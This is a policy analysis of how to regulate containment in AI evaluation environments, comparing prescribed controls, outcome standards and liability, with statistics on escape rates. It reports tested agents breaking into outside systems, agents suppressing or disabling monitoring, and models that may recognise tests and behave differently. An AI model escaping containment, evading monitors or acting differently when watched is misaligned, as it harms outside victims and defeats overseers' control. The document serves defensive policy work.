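# Do Prescribed Technical Controls for AI Evaluation Environments Reduce Risk?

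## Evaluation environments and the three kinds of rule for them

An evaluation environment is the set of computers, networks, accounts and tools in which a developer or a government institute tests an AI model, before or outside its public release. In some tests, the model only answers questions. In others, it works as an agent, pursuing a task over many steps by running code, using software tools and reading the results. In a test of hacking ability, for instance, the agent has to break into a target system. Containment means keeping the model from affecting anything outside the environment during the test.

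In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and agents being tested at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. Legislators and officials are now writing rules for such tests. They can require specific controls, penalise bad outcomes, or require each lab to write and follow its own plan.

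### What an evaluation environment contains

The central part of an evaluation environment is the sandbox, an isolated machine or virtual machine in which the model can run code. The model usually runs elsewhere. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes open-source software in which the testing program runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it when the model's output calls for them, so the model's actions and their effects take place inside the sandbox. AISI grades isolation on three scales, and a test can be strict on one and loose on another. The scales cover which tools the model may use, how hard it is to break out into the host computer, and what the model can reach over the network.

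According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, before July 2026 the company gave each run its own container (a lightweight form of sandbox) with a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a package installer. It controlled the network boundary separately. Some runs were to have no internet access, while others could fetch web pages through an intermediate server that applied central rules on what to let through. Egress controls are restrictions like these on what traffic may leave an environment and where it may go. Agents also needed software packages, so OpenAI kept an internal mirror, a server that holds copies of public software so that the containers need not contact the public sites. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the mirror had its own internet connection. An environment "without internet access" may therefore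 still contain a machine that is connected to the internet.

Credentials are the passwords and digital tokens that give access to these services. At OpenAI, many workloads shared a single credential for the mirror. The Australian Signals Directorate, in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), advises using short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. Monitoring covers live alerts and stored transcripts of what each agent did. Shutdown is the ability to stop the runs and cut off the machines. In July, AISI did both within an hour of an alert, though the alert came from its general security monitoring and the institute had built no live monitoring for that evaluation.

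Testers often switch off a model's other protections, so containment depends more on the environment than an outsider might expect. Developers release their models with classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous use. If a model fails a hacking test with the filters on, the tester cannot know whether the model lacked the skill or the filter stopped it. The developer needs to know which, since the result determines what safeguards the released model should have. OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, all give this reason for testing without the filters. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." The models in the tests it covers kept their safety training, but Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions that lack it.

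Internet access is a more contested choice. Most of Anthropic's hacking tests are supposed to run without it. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI allowed it deliberately, partly so that agents could download tools and partly because a capable human attacker would have it too. A model tested without the internet may look weaker than it would be in a criminal's hands. In its June 2026 engineering guide, AISI writes of "matching containment to the risk of the work", which leaves much to the judgement of whoever runs the test.

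### Three ways to write the same duty

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003) sort rules into three kinds by the stage of an organisation's work at which they intervene. The stages are planning, acting, and the outputs of those actions, some of which harm other people.

A prescriptive (or technology-based) rule applies at the acting stage and names the equipment or steps that an organisation must use. An outcome-based (or performance-based) rule sets a result to achieve or avoid and lets the organisation choose how. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage and requires the organisation to analyse its own risks, write a plan that contains certain elements and, in most versions, follow it.

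One example is the duty to keep a model away from other people's computers while it is being tested. This wording is illustrative and does not come from an actual bill.

| Kind of rule | The duty | What an inspector looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | No machine on which a model under test can run code may have a route to the public internet. | The network configuration |
| Outcome-based | A developer pays a penalty for every outside system that its model enters without authorisation during a test. | Whether an intrusion took place |
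| Management-based | Before each test the developer identifies the routes by which the model could reach outside systems, writes down how it will close or watch them, names a person who can stop the test, and keeps to the plan. | The plan, and the records of whether staff followed it |

A lab could comply with the prescriptive version and still suffer an intrusion through a route the drafters had not thought of. Under the outcome-based version, a careless lab faces no penalty as long as it is lucky. Under the management-based version, a lab can write a poor plan and follow it faithfully.

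Actual proposals mix the kinds. In August 2026 Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, said he wanted "explicit containment prescription guidelines" in the FRONTIER Act, a pending AI bill. According to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026), the existing text relies on independent safety evaluations, audits and incident reports. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) publicised in July, would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, but it does not specify a mechanism. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.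 This agreement is closest to the management-based model, although it has no statute behind it.

### When each kind of rule should work

For Coglianese and Lazer, the choice depends on two things the regulator can find out. One is whether the regulated firms are alike, meaning that most of them operate in similar ways at a given time and that their technology stays fairly stable. If so, the government can work out one good set of controls and require it of every firm. Otherwise, a single rule will demand too much of some firms and too little of others, and will go out of date. It may also remove the incentive to look for better controls.

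The other is whether the government can measure the result at a reasonable cost. When it can, outcome-based rules usually achieve the goal at lower cost than prescriptive ones, because each firm picks the cheapest method that works.

Both approaches work poorly when firms differ and results are hard to measure, and Coglianese and Lazer find a strong theoretical case for management-based rules in those conditions. Their best-known example is meat processing. Inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to find the points in its own process where contamination could occur, set limits for those points, check them and keep records. The rule is meant to make use of the firm's knowledge of its own process, which is better than the government's. But it does not give the firm a motive to use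 that knowledge well, and Coglianese and Lazer warn that the benefits are only potential, since a firm may not carry out a costly plan in a way that serves the public. Some laws do little to ensure that it does. Massachusetts, for example, required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less but did not require them to follow the plans.

AI evaluation looks, on the whole, like the difficult case for prescriptive rules. Test set-ups vary between organisations and even within one, as OpenAI's did between workloads. The technology also keeps changing. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. But some parts of these environments are more alike than others. Nearly every environment for testing agents has a connection to some outside network, credentials and a way to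 stop a run. A prescriptive rule confined to those parts might fit all of them tolerably well, even if no single design for the whole environment would.

It is harder to judge whether a regulator could measure results. An intrusion into someone else's computer is a distinct event and much easier to define than "safe food", but somebody has to notice it. Anthropic found three intrusions only by reviewing 141,006 past test runs, and the two victims it had reached by the time it published had not detected anything. A regulator that wanted to penalise labs for intrusions would therefore depend largely on the labs' own records.

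The two conditions give a presumption about which rule should do best, but no evidence that it does. The legal scholar David Thaw, who applied the scheme to computer security, also found it incomplete. *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2014) points out that a law can be one kind on paper and another in practice. American state laws required firms to disclose data breaches, but included a safe harbour, which exempted firms that had adopted a specified control. Firms adopted the control, so the disclosure laws worked much like prescriptive ones.

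### What "reduces risk" means

The risk from a year of testing is roughly the number of containment failures multiplied by the average harm each one does. Egress controls are meant mainly to reduce the number of failures, while monitoring and shutdown are meant to limit the harm by ending failures early. If a rule prevented frequent trivial failures but made a rare serious kind more likely, the number of failures could fall while the average harm rose, so a lower count would not show that the risk had fallen.

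The number of containment failures also depends on how much testing a lab does. A lab that stops testing has no failures, but it also learns nothing about its models, so it makes more sense to count failures per run. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed. Research on ordinary computer security uses a similar measure, the breach rate, which is the number of security breaches per organisation or per sector in a given period. The breach rate does not measure the harm per breach, so a lower rate does not by itself show that risk has fallen.

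### How to tell whether a mandate worked

A security mandate is any binding requirement to adopt security controls or a security programme. Measuring its effect would require comparing what happened to organisations under the mandate with what would have happened to the same organisations without it. Nobody can observe that second outcome, called the counterfactual, so every study has to use a substitute for it.

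The simplest substitute is to compare organisations with their own past. This before-and-after comparison fails whenever something else changes at the same time, as always happens in computer security when attackers get new tools or firms move their data to new systems. Comparing organisations that have a control with those that do not is vulnerable to selection effects, because the groups may have differed before the control was introduced. Firms that volunteer for a security certificate are probably more careful than other firms and would have had fewer breaches anyway. Selection can also make a control look less effective than it is, when governments regulate the sectors that attackers target most.

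The difference-in-differences method combines the two comparisons by subtracting the change in an unregulated group from the change in the regulated group over the same period. In an invented example, a country orders its 200 banks, but not its 200 retailers, to adopt a security programme.

| Reported breaches (invented figures) | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks, under the mandate | 40 | 44 | +4 |
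| Retailers, no mandate | 30 | 42 | +12 |

Before and after, the banks got worse. Set beside the retailers in the second year alone, they also look slightly worse, 44 against 42. But attacks rose everywhere that year. Had the banks followed the retailers they would have gone from 40 to 52, so the estimated effect is:

(44 − 40) − (42 − 30) = −8

That is eight breaches fewer than expected. The permanent difference between banks and retailers does not affect this estimate, because the method compares only changes. But the estimate depends on the assumption that breaches in both groups would have moved in parallel without the mandate, which could mean by the same number or by the same percentage. The retailers' breaches rose by 40 per cent, and if the banks' had risen by the same percentage, they would have reached 56 and the mandate would have prevented twelve.

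The assumption is weakest when an unusually bad year prompted the mandate. The next year tends to be more ordinary whatever the government does, and people credit the new rule for the improvement.

The figures also count only breaches that somebody noticed and reported. A law that requires organisations to report breaches will raise the count even if the true number stays the same, and so will a rule that requires better monitoring. Suppose the invented banks reported half of their breaches before the mandate and 80 per cent after it. The 40 reported breaches would then stand for 80 real ones, and the 44 for 55. Real breaches would have fallen by almost a third while the official count rose. If a reporting law covers both banks and retailers, comparing the two groups removes much of the distortion, but if only the regulated group starts looking harder for breaches, difference-in-differences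 will make the mandate seem less useful than it was.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026 and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It later found a fourth, then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. A chart of known incidents would show a jump in late July because that is when people looked for them.

Thaw tries to get round these problems with real data. He tracks breaches of personal information from 2000 to 2010 and separates organisations that were already regulated from those that were not. Each group gives some indication of what the other might have done under different rules.

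Such a comparison would be hard to make for AI labs. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and a national rule would probably reach all those in the country on the same day, leaving no similar group outside it. There are also few known failures so far. A lab that averaged four a year, each independent of the others, would have two or fewer in about one year out of four by chance alone, and a government that had just introduced a rule could easily mistake such a year for evidence that the rule worked. Most of the usable evidence comes from hospitals, banks and retailers, which are far more numerous and have been subject to security mandates for decades.

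## The case for prescribing technical controls

A binding list would name the controls every evaluation environment must have, so an inspector could fault a lab for a missing control before any model did harm. Congressman Suhas Subramanyam, who wants containment rules added to the FRONTIER Act, is asking for roughly this. Most of the supporting arguments come from security specialists and government agencies, though several of them recommend the controls without asking for a law.

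### Preventing harm to outsiders

In *Downwind of the Labs*, Mogull (2026), chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compares the July incidents to accidents at a chemical plant. When a large cloud provider fails, the firms whose services fail with it had chosen it and signed a contract, but Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and no say in the test. Governments regulate chemical plants because the fumes drift over people who likewise have no contract and no say. A plant owner or lab that counts only its own losses will spend too little on protecting others.

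That reasoning would justify a fine for each intrusion just as well as a list of controls. But a fine comes after the damage, while an inspector checking the list can find an open network route before the first run. Every inspection also produces a result, whereas known containment failures are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence that a lab is careful. Inspection results are useful only if labs that pass go on to have fewer or milder failures.

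Mogull advises anyone who runs AI agents to build isolation on the assumption that the agent is hostile, monitor it without relying on its own logs, and keep a kill switch that works without its cooperation. Mogull does not propose a statute, and warns that governments may bring "a sledgehammer instead of a screwdriver" if the incidents continue, but a drafter could turn each of these recommendations into a rule fairly easily.

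### Controls that specialists already treat as basic

Supporters of a list can point out that its main items are not new. In May 2026, two months before the incidents, agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published joint guidance on AI agents. CyberScoop reported that the agencies recommended giving each agent its own verified identity and short-lived credentials, and having a person approve high-impact actions.

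In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, added similar items to its Information Security Manual, a catalogue of numbered controls. One new item, ISM-2143, recommends that applications and workloads use unique credentials, not shared with each other or across development, testing and live systems. Many of OpenAI's workloads had shared a single credential for the package mirror. An inspector using this item could have marked that as a failure without knowing anything about the models. It is harder to say whether separate credentials would have stopped the agents.

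Governments give much the same advice about defending ordinary networks. Australia's Department of Home Affairs told federal agencies to respond to faster, AI-assisted attacks by fixing security fundamentals they had long neglected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The department pointed them to the Australian Signals Directorate's Essential Eight, a short set of baseline measures. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies firms against a similar list.

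Agreement among specialists is some evidence that a control is sensible. But most of their experience comes from networks whose owners are trying to keep attackers out. In a test of hacking ability, the operator deliberately puts a capable attacker inside. Installing software updates promptly, for example, does a lot to protect an office network, but may do little to secure a sandbox if the model can find flaws that nobody has reported.

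### What an inspector can verify

An inspector could check containment without having to "get into these models", which President Trump has told reporters is "very hard" for an outsider because the models are so complex. The inspector could put a simple script in the sandbox in place of the model and have it try to contact an outside server. The operator could then list every credential in the environment with its expiry time, start a dummy run, and stop it while the inspector timed the shutdown. These are ordinary tasks for a network engineer, and two inspectors would usually reach the same answer.

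The wording of the rule still matters. A script that tested only the direct route out of one of OpenAI's "no internet" containers might have found that route closed, even though the internal mirror had its own internet connection. A useful rule would therefore have to cover every machine the sandbox can reach, and every machine those machines can reach. Even then, a pass would mean only that the inspector's script had found no way out, and a capable model may try things the script did not.

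### A common floor for a small industry

Careful containment takes time, and a lab that takes that time may fall behind rivals that do not. Suppose isolation adds three weeks to the testing of each new model. A lab that chooses to isolate its tests then releases three weeks later than a competitor that does not. If the law requires both labs to isolate their tests, both release three weeks later, so neither gains an advantage.

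Some evidence suggests that this pressure is real. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report based on OpenAI's internal emails. According to the report, executives called for faster model testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks, months before the Hugging Face intrusion. Duball also quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, on the "race dynamics" behind unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public. Pascal wants legal liability as well as regulation, so his remark does not specifically support a prescribed list of controls.

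The labs' leaders have said they would accept some outside checking. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and for third parties to verify that models adhere to safety measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, according to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026). One would expect such statements from competitors willing to accept a restraint as long as it binds everyone, though agreeing in public commits them to very little. Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, said, "I am not in favor of leaving it to the companies".

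A minimum standard applies only to the labs that a government can regulate. An American rule could bind the main American developers but not their Chinese competitors. An Australian rule would have little effect on tests in California unless Australia made compliance a condition of selling in Australia.

Within one country, though, the number of places to inspect is small. Six companies signed the White House's safety accord in September, and some of them use the same outside testers. The law firm Sibenco notes that three sets of incidents, at Anthropic, at Meta and in a second OpenAI case, arose in the evaluation environment of one testing company, Irregular. A single inspection there could have covered tests for three developers. The rule would therefore have to apply to whoever operates the environment, including contractors and government institutes such as AISI, as well as to the model's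 developer.

Counting companies makes the inspectors' job look easier than it is. A lab may create thousands of sandboxes in a week, each with slightly different settings, and delete each one the same day. Inspectors could not check them all, so they would have to examine the templates the lab builds them from and the systems that many runs share, such as the mirror and the network boundary. They would then have to sample records to see whether staff had made exceptions.

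### The Australian guidance item by item

ASD's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, is among the most detailed official texts on the subject. On 16 October, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and other federal bodies published their own advice on hardening sandboxes. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the most detailed federal guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests. Labs are not legally required to follow either document.

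The Australian text covers higher-risk tests of hacking ability, where an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or where the tester has weakened or switched off the model's safeguards. It does not cover agents in everyday use. ASD applies its advice to the whole "testing harness", meaning the controls, tools, monitoring, workflows and infrastructure around the model, of which the sandbox is only one part.

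ASD wants testers to begin with threat modelling, or working out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, and then to give the agent as few permissions as possible. Short-lived credentials limit what the agent can do with any permission it steals, because each token expires after a set time and the workload has to request another. An operator who suspects misuse can refuse that request or revoke the current token. ASD also advises testers to rehearse their emergency shutdown, because an untested shutdown may leave some machines running.

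The warning about prompts and model safeguards is the item most specific to AI. A tester can instruct a model to stay inside the test environment, but the instruction works only if the model follows it, and other text can override it. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent acts on them. A blocked network route stays blocked even when this happens. ASD considers prompt injection impossible to fix and recommends controls in the harness, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*.

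ASD's advice does not separate rules that an inspector could check from matters of judgement, but a legislator would have to separate them. The checks in this table are illustrations.

| ASD's advice | What an inspector could check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Model the threats before testing | Whether a dated threat model exists for this test | Whether it covers the routes that matter |
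| Limit permissions | Which accounts, tools and networks the agent can use | Which of them the test really needs |
| Use short-lived credentials that operators can revoke | Expiry times, and how long a trial revocation takes | How short a lifetime is short enough |
| Test the emergency shutdown | The date of the last drill, and a repeat of it | When an operator ought to stop a run |
| Monitor the agent | Whether a staged forbidden action sets off an alert | Which behaviour is suspicious |
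| Do not rely solely on prompts or model safeguards | Whether the barriers hold when a script replaces the model | Whether those barriers would hold against a better attacker |
| Plan for incidents and keep people in charge | Whether there is a plan, with named people on duty | Whether those people would decide well |
| Learn from incidents and fix vulnerabilities | Records of what the lab fixed and when | Whether it drew the right lessons |

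The guidance on credentials and shutdown is the closest to being ready for a statute, but a drafter would still need to add numbers, such as a maximum token lifetime or interval between drills, because ASD's key actions contain none. The guidance on threat modelling is the furthest from ready. A law could require a threat model, but an inspector who checked only that the document existed would learn almost nothing about its quality. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, that duty is management-based, as is much of the other guidance. ASD wrote primarily for the senior leaders who authorise tests and manage their risks, which may explain why so much of the advice concerns decisions. Anyone converting the guidance into binding controls would have to leave much of it out or combine the controls with a duty to plan.

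### The call for air-gapped testing

Some specialists want a simpler and stricter control: an air-gapped environment, which has no wired or wireless connection to any outside network. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, Alspach reports for the trade publication CRN that cybersecurity experts think such environments may now be essential for the models with the most powerful hacking abilities. The experts doubt that standard restrictions are still enough because OpenAI's agents got past the network restrictions meant to keep them off the internet.

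An air gap is attractive as a legal rule because it takes one sentence to write and an inspector can check for it by looking for cables and radios. It also depends much less than a filter does on the model being too weak to defeat it, and it would probably become outdated more slowly than the other controls in this debate.

The article is not quite a neutral survey, however. One of its experts, Konrad, is a vice president at the technology firm WWT and describes a centre there where customers can test advanced models, so his company benefits if isolated testing becomes normal. The experts also speak of what "may" be essential, and recommending a practice for the most dangerous tests is a weaker position than asking for a law that covers all tests.

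Air-gapping a test is difficult in practice because the model usually runs on servers outside the sandbox. A lab would have to put those servers behind the gap too, or keep a link that a strict rule would forbid. An outside tester that reaches a developer's model over the internet could not comply unless the developer handed over a copy or did the testing on its own premises. Developers guard copies closely because anyone who steals one has the model. Staff would also have to carry in every software package, and the test would no longer resemble an attack by a criminal with a normal internet connection.

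The AI Security Institute (AISI) chose a less drastic remedy for its own environment. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests in response to its own incident, which it had reported in August, and announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluation work. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) lists tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring and a reassessment of how the institute designs the tests. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, AISI made these changes within weeks, which suggests that a moderate list of prescribed controls would not be prohibitively hard to meet. It is too early to know how well the changes work.

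### The White House Accord

The United States has so far taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI in December.) The two-page accord commits each company to four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduces much of the wording. The first layer is "robust internal controls" to monitor what models can do "during training and deployment" and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The others are an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board.

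The quoted wording doesn't mention evaluation environments, and a lawyer could argue about whether a test before release counts as training, deployment or neither. The clause on hacking would, on any natural reading, cover an intrusion during a test, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects it to the testing incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. But the clause specifies a result without naming a control that would achieve it.

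On 3 December the companies agreed to announce by the end of the month how they would put the controls in place, and to have "minimum internal standards" for them by 31 January 2027. A Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives these dates but does not include the text of the standards, and none of the companies appears to have published it by early December. The White House's summary again mentions keeping models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways" and again leaves out test environments.

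The task force behind these dates pays attention to testing. According to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, its first "action" followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. The January standards could therefore contain specific containment controls. If they do, legislators will have a draft list that the regulated companies have already accepted. The accord itself also acknowledges that the government may one day write its measures into law.

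For now the accord lacks most of what supporters of a list want. The standards are internal, and the published commitments do not require the six companies to share them, so a lab with a weak standard could still undercut the rest. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which may narrow the differences. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Duball found no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the accord "morally binding".

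### Whether a list can keep up

The main objection to a fixed list is that models improve faster than laws change. A restriction that contains one model may not contain its successor, so a lab could meet every requirement on the list while testing behind barriers that no longer work. The Five Eyes agencies have warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that a congressional task force's earlier AI proposals, which Congress had not yet turned into law, were "rendered obsolete", partly by technical progress.

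Supporters reply that governments can revise a list, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is a good example. On 24 July 2026, ASD (2026) issued a public notice about the Hugging Face incident. It added the new credential controls to its manual in August and published the full guidance on testing in November, about sixteen weeks after the notice. ASD also removes items, and its *ISM December 2025 changes* (2025) records that it dropped its recommendation that users change their passwords at fixed intervals.

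But ASD can revise its manual quickly because it is editing its own advice. Congress would have to vote again to amend a list in a statute. The reply is much more convincing if the statute gives an agency the power to set and update the controls, though the agency would probably still have to consult the industry before making a change that carried penalties. Sixteen weeks is also a long time when several new models may appear in a year.

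The other reply is that a list need only set a minimum. A lab would still have to take any further precautions its own tests showed were necessary, and an outdated item would leave it no worse protected than it would be with no rule. This holds as long as the item does not force the lab to do something harmful and managers do not stop at the minimum. A safe harbour, however, would encourage managers to stop there.

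How quickly a list becomes outdated also depends on what is in it. A rule that requires a particular filter between the sandbox and the internet works only if the model cannot defeat the filter, which becomes less certain as models grow more capable. Rules that take something away from the model last longer, because an agent cannot use a credential that has expired or keep running on a machine that an operator has switched off. A drafter worried about obsolescence could make only these controls binding and leave filters, monitoring thresholds and the choice of tools to guidance that an agency can rewrite.

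## The case for judging labs by results

A legislator who writes a list of controls has to guess which of them will still work against next year's models. Outcome-based rules leave that guess to the labs, which must either show that their controls work or pay penalties when those controls fail.

The labs can probably guess better than regulators because they know their own systems. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, finds that safety regulation fails to reduce risk by the right amount when the regulator lacks knowledge about the risks that firms pose. An official drafting containment rules in June 2026 would have had little reason to ask whether OpenAI's package mirror had its own internet connection, but the engineers who ran the mirror could have looked it up.

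A rule about results also goes out of date slowly. A rule such as "Do not enter other people's computers" needs no amendment when models improve, and labs have to do more to comply with it because stronger models take more work to contain.

Charging labs for intrusions also gives them an incentive to search for better controls. Suppose a lab carries out 200,000 test runs a year, one run in 20,000 ends in an intrusion, and the government charges $5 million for each intrusion. The lab can expect ten intrusions a year and a bill of $50 million. Any change that halves the intrusion rate is worth up to $25 million a year to the lab, whether or not a regulator has thought of it. The lab might pay outside hackers to attack its environment, or drop a dangerous test from which it learns little.

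A government can judge labs by results before or after harm occurs. A performance standard requires a lab to demonstrate a certain level of containment before it may use an environment, while liability makes the lab pay after its model has harmed somebody.

### Writing a performance standard for containment

A standard might read, for example: "In any one run, the chance that the model acts on an outside system without authorisation must be below 1 in 10,000." A regulator would have to settle several points before testing anyone against it.

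"Acts on an outside system" has to include an agent that logs in somewhere with a leaked password, even if it broke no barrier on the way. The standard would also have to list permitted actions, because a list of permitted machines would not be enough for tests like AISI's, which deliberately allowed internet access. An agent may have a good reason to download a tool from a code-sharing site but no good reason to submit code there.

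The regulator also has to set the length of a run. An agent that works for three days has more chances to get out than one that works for ten minutes, and a lab could pass easily by testing only short runs.

The agents' goals matter just as much. Runs on ordinary tasks show how often agents would escape in normal use, but most agents never try, so each run provides little evidence. Each run provides more when agents are told to break out. If such instructions made an escape 100 times as likely, 300 runs without an escape would give the regulator as much evidence as 30,000 ordinary ones. But nobody knows the true multiple, and it probably differs between models.

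An escape during the test must not hurt anyone. The regulator could surround the environment with decoy machines that imitate outside websites and companies and record every contact. These decoys must have no route to the real internet, so even a pure performance standard depends on one prescriptive control.

A pass would apply only to the model and settings tested. Changing the model, the network or the agent's tools would require a new test. A lab that changes these every few weeks would have to test often, so the cost of each test is important.

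### How many clean runs a lab would need

Suppose every run has the same chance *p* of an escape, and no run affects another. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high escape rate makes a long clean record unlikely. By convention, the 95 per cent upper bound is the escape rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

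(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and therefore:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a lab needs about 30,000 runs without an escape to show that the escape rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, that many runs would produce at least one escape at least 95 per cent of the time.

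The last column of this table applies each rate to 141,006 runs, the number that Anthropic reviewed in July.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the escape rate | Escapes in 141,006 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,410 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 141 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 14 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 |

A large lab could manage 30,000 runs, but a small testing company might not be able to. Meeting the standard also gives only modest assurance, because a lab that barely met it could still expect 14 escapes over a workload the size of Anthropic's.

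A test that allows no escapes will also fail many labs that meet the standard. Anthropic's rate of about one intrusion in 23,500 runs is well below the limit. If that were the true rate and the runs were independent, Anthropic would have only about a 28 per cent chance of completing 30,000 runs without an escape. To pass 95 per cent of the time, a lab would need a true rate of about 1 in 585,000. The regulator could allow one escape, but the lab would then need about 47,400 runs to give the same assurance.

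### Agents that share information or recognise a test

The calculation treats each run as independent, but runs are not independent when agents can communicate, because once one agent finds a way out, the others can use it. About 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, according to the court filing described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It would be a mistake to count them as 700 independent escapes, or to count 700 agents that did not escape as 700 independent successes.

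The standard correction for this in survey statistics is to divide the number of runs by roughly 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs in the same group. With a correlation of only 0.01, 30,000 clean runs in 30 groups of 1,000 are equivalent to about 2,730 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 910. If the agents in each group share everything, so that they all escape or none does, the 30,000 runs are equivalent to 30 and the bound is about 1 in 10. The regulator could keep the agents strictly apart, but the result would then describe conditions that the lab does not normally use.

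A model may also recognise the test, staying inside the environment when it detects an inspector's decoys but behaving differently in the lab's everyday evaluations. If it recognises nine acceptance runs in ten and never tries to escape in those, only 3,000 of the 30,000 runs are informative, and the bound is 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every run, no number of runs can show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test.

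Judging labs by results also requires detecting escapes. If monitoring catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. Decoys outside the agents' reach would give a more reliable count of escapes.

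All of these problems make an environment with a clean record look more secure than it is. An escape, by contrast, proves that a way out existed. A performance test is therefore much better at showing that an environment is weak than at showing that it is secure.

### When liability works

Liability needs no acceptance test, because the government acts only after harm occurs. The prospect of paying for that harm is supposed to make the lab careful beforehand. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation does better, including administrative cost and whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk. In AI testing, both of these seem to favour liability, since the courts have nothing to do until something goes wrong and the labs know more about the risk.

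The other two are the chance that the firm cannot pay for all the harm it does and the chance that it never faces a suit. Either one weakens the incentive, as a simplified version of the argument shows. Let *x* be what the lab spends on containment, *p*(*x*) the chance of a harmful escape at that level of spending, and *h* the harm. Society does best when the lab minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But a lab that can pay at most *y*, and has a chance *q* of having to pay, will minimise:

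*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

Suppose an escape could do $50 billion of harm, the lab could pay at most $10 billion, and victims would trace the harm to the lab half the time. The lab expects to pay $5 billion per escape, a tenth of the harm. A control that cuts the chance of an escape by 1 in 1,000 saves society $50 million on average but saves the lab only $5 million. If the control costs $20 million, the lab will not buy it, even though it would save society more than it costs.

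Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay damages in full. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, counts a firm's liability insurance along with its assets, so requiring insurance would reduce the problem. Big AI developers could probably pay for intrusions like those of 2026, but they might not be able to pay for an attack that shut down hospitals or a power grid. A small company that runs tests for them would be unable to pay at a much lower level of damages.

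Courts could raise damages to correct for harm that is hard to trace. If victims trace one escape in three, tripling damages restores the firm's incentive to prevent escapes. However, a larger award is more likely to exceed what the firm can pay, so this remedy works worst for the most serious harm.

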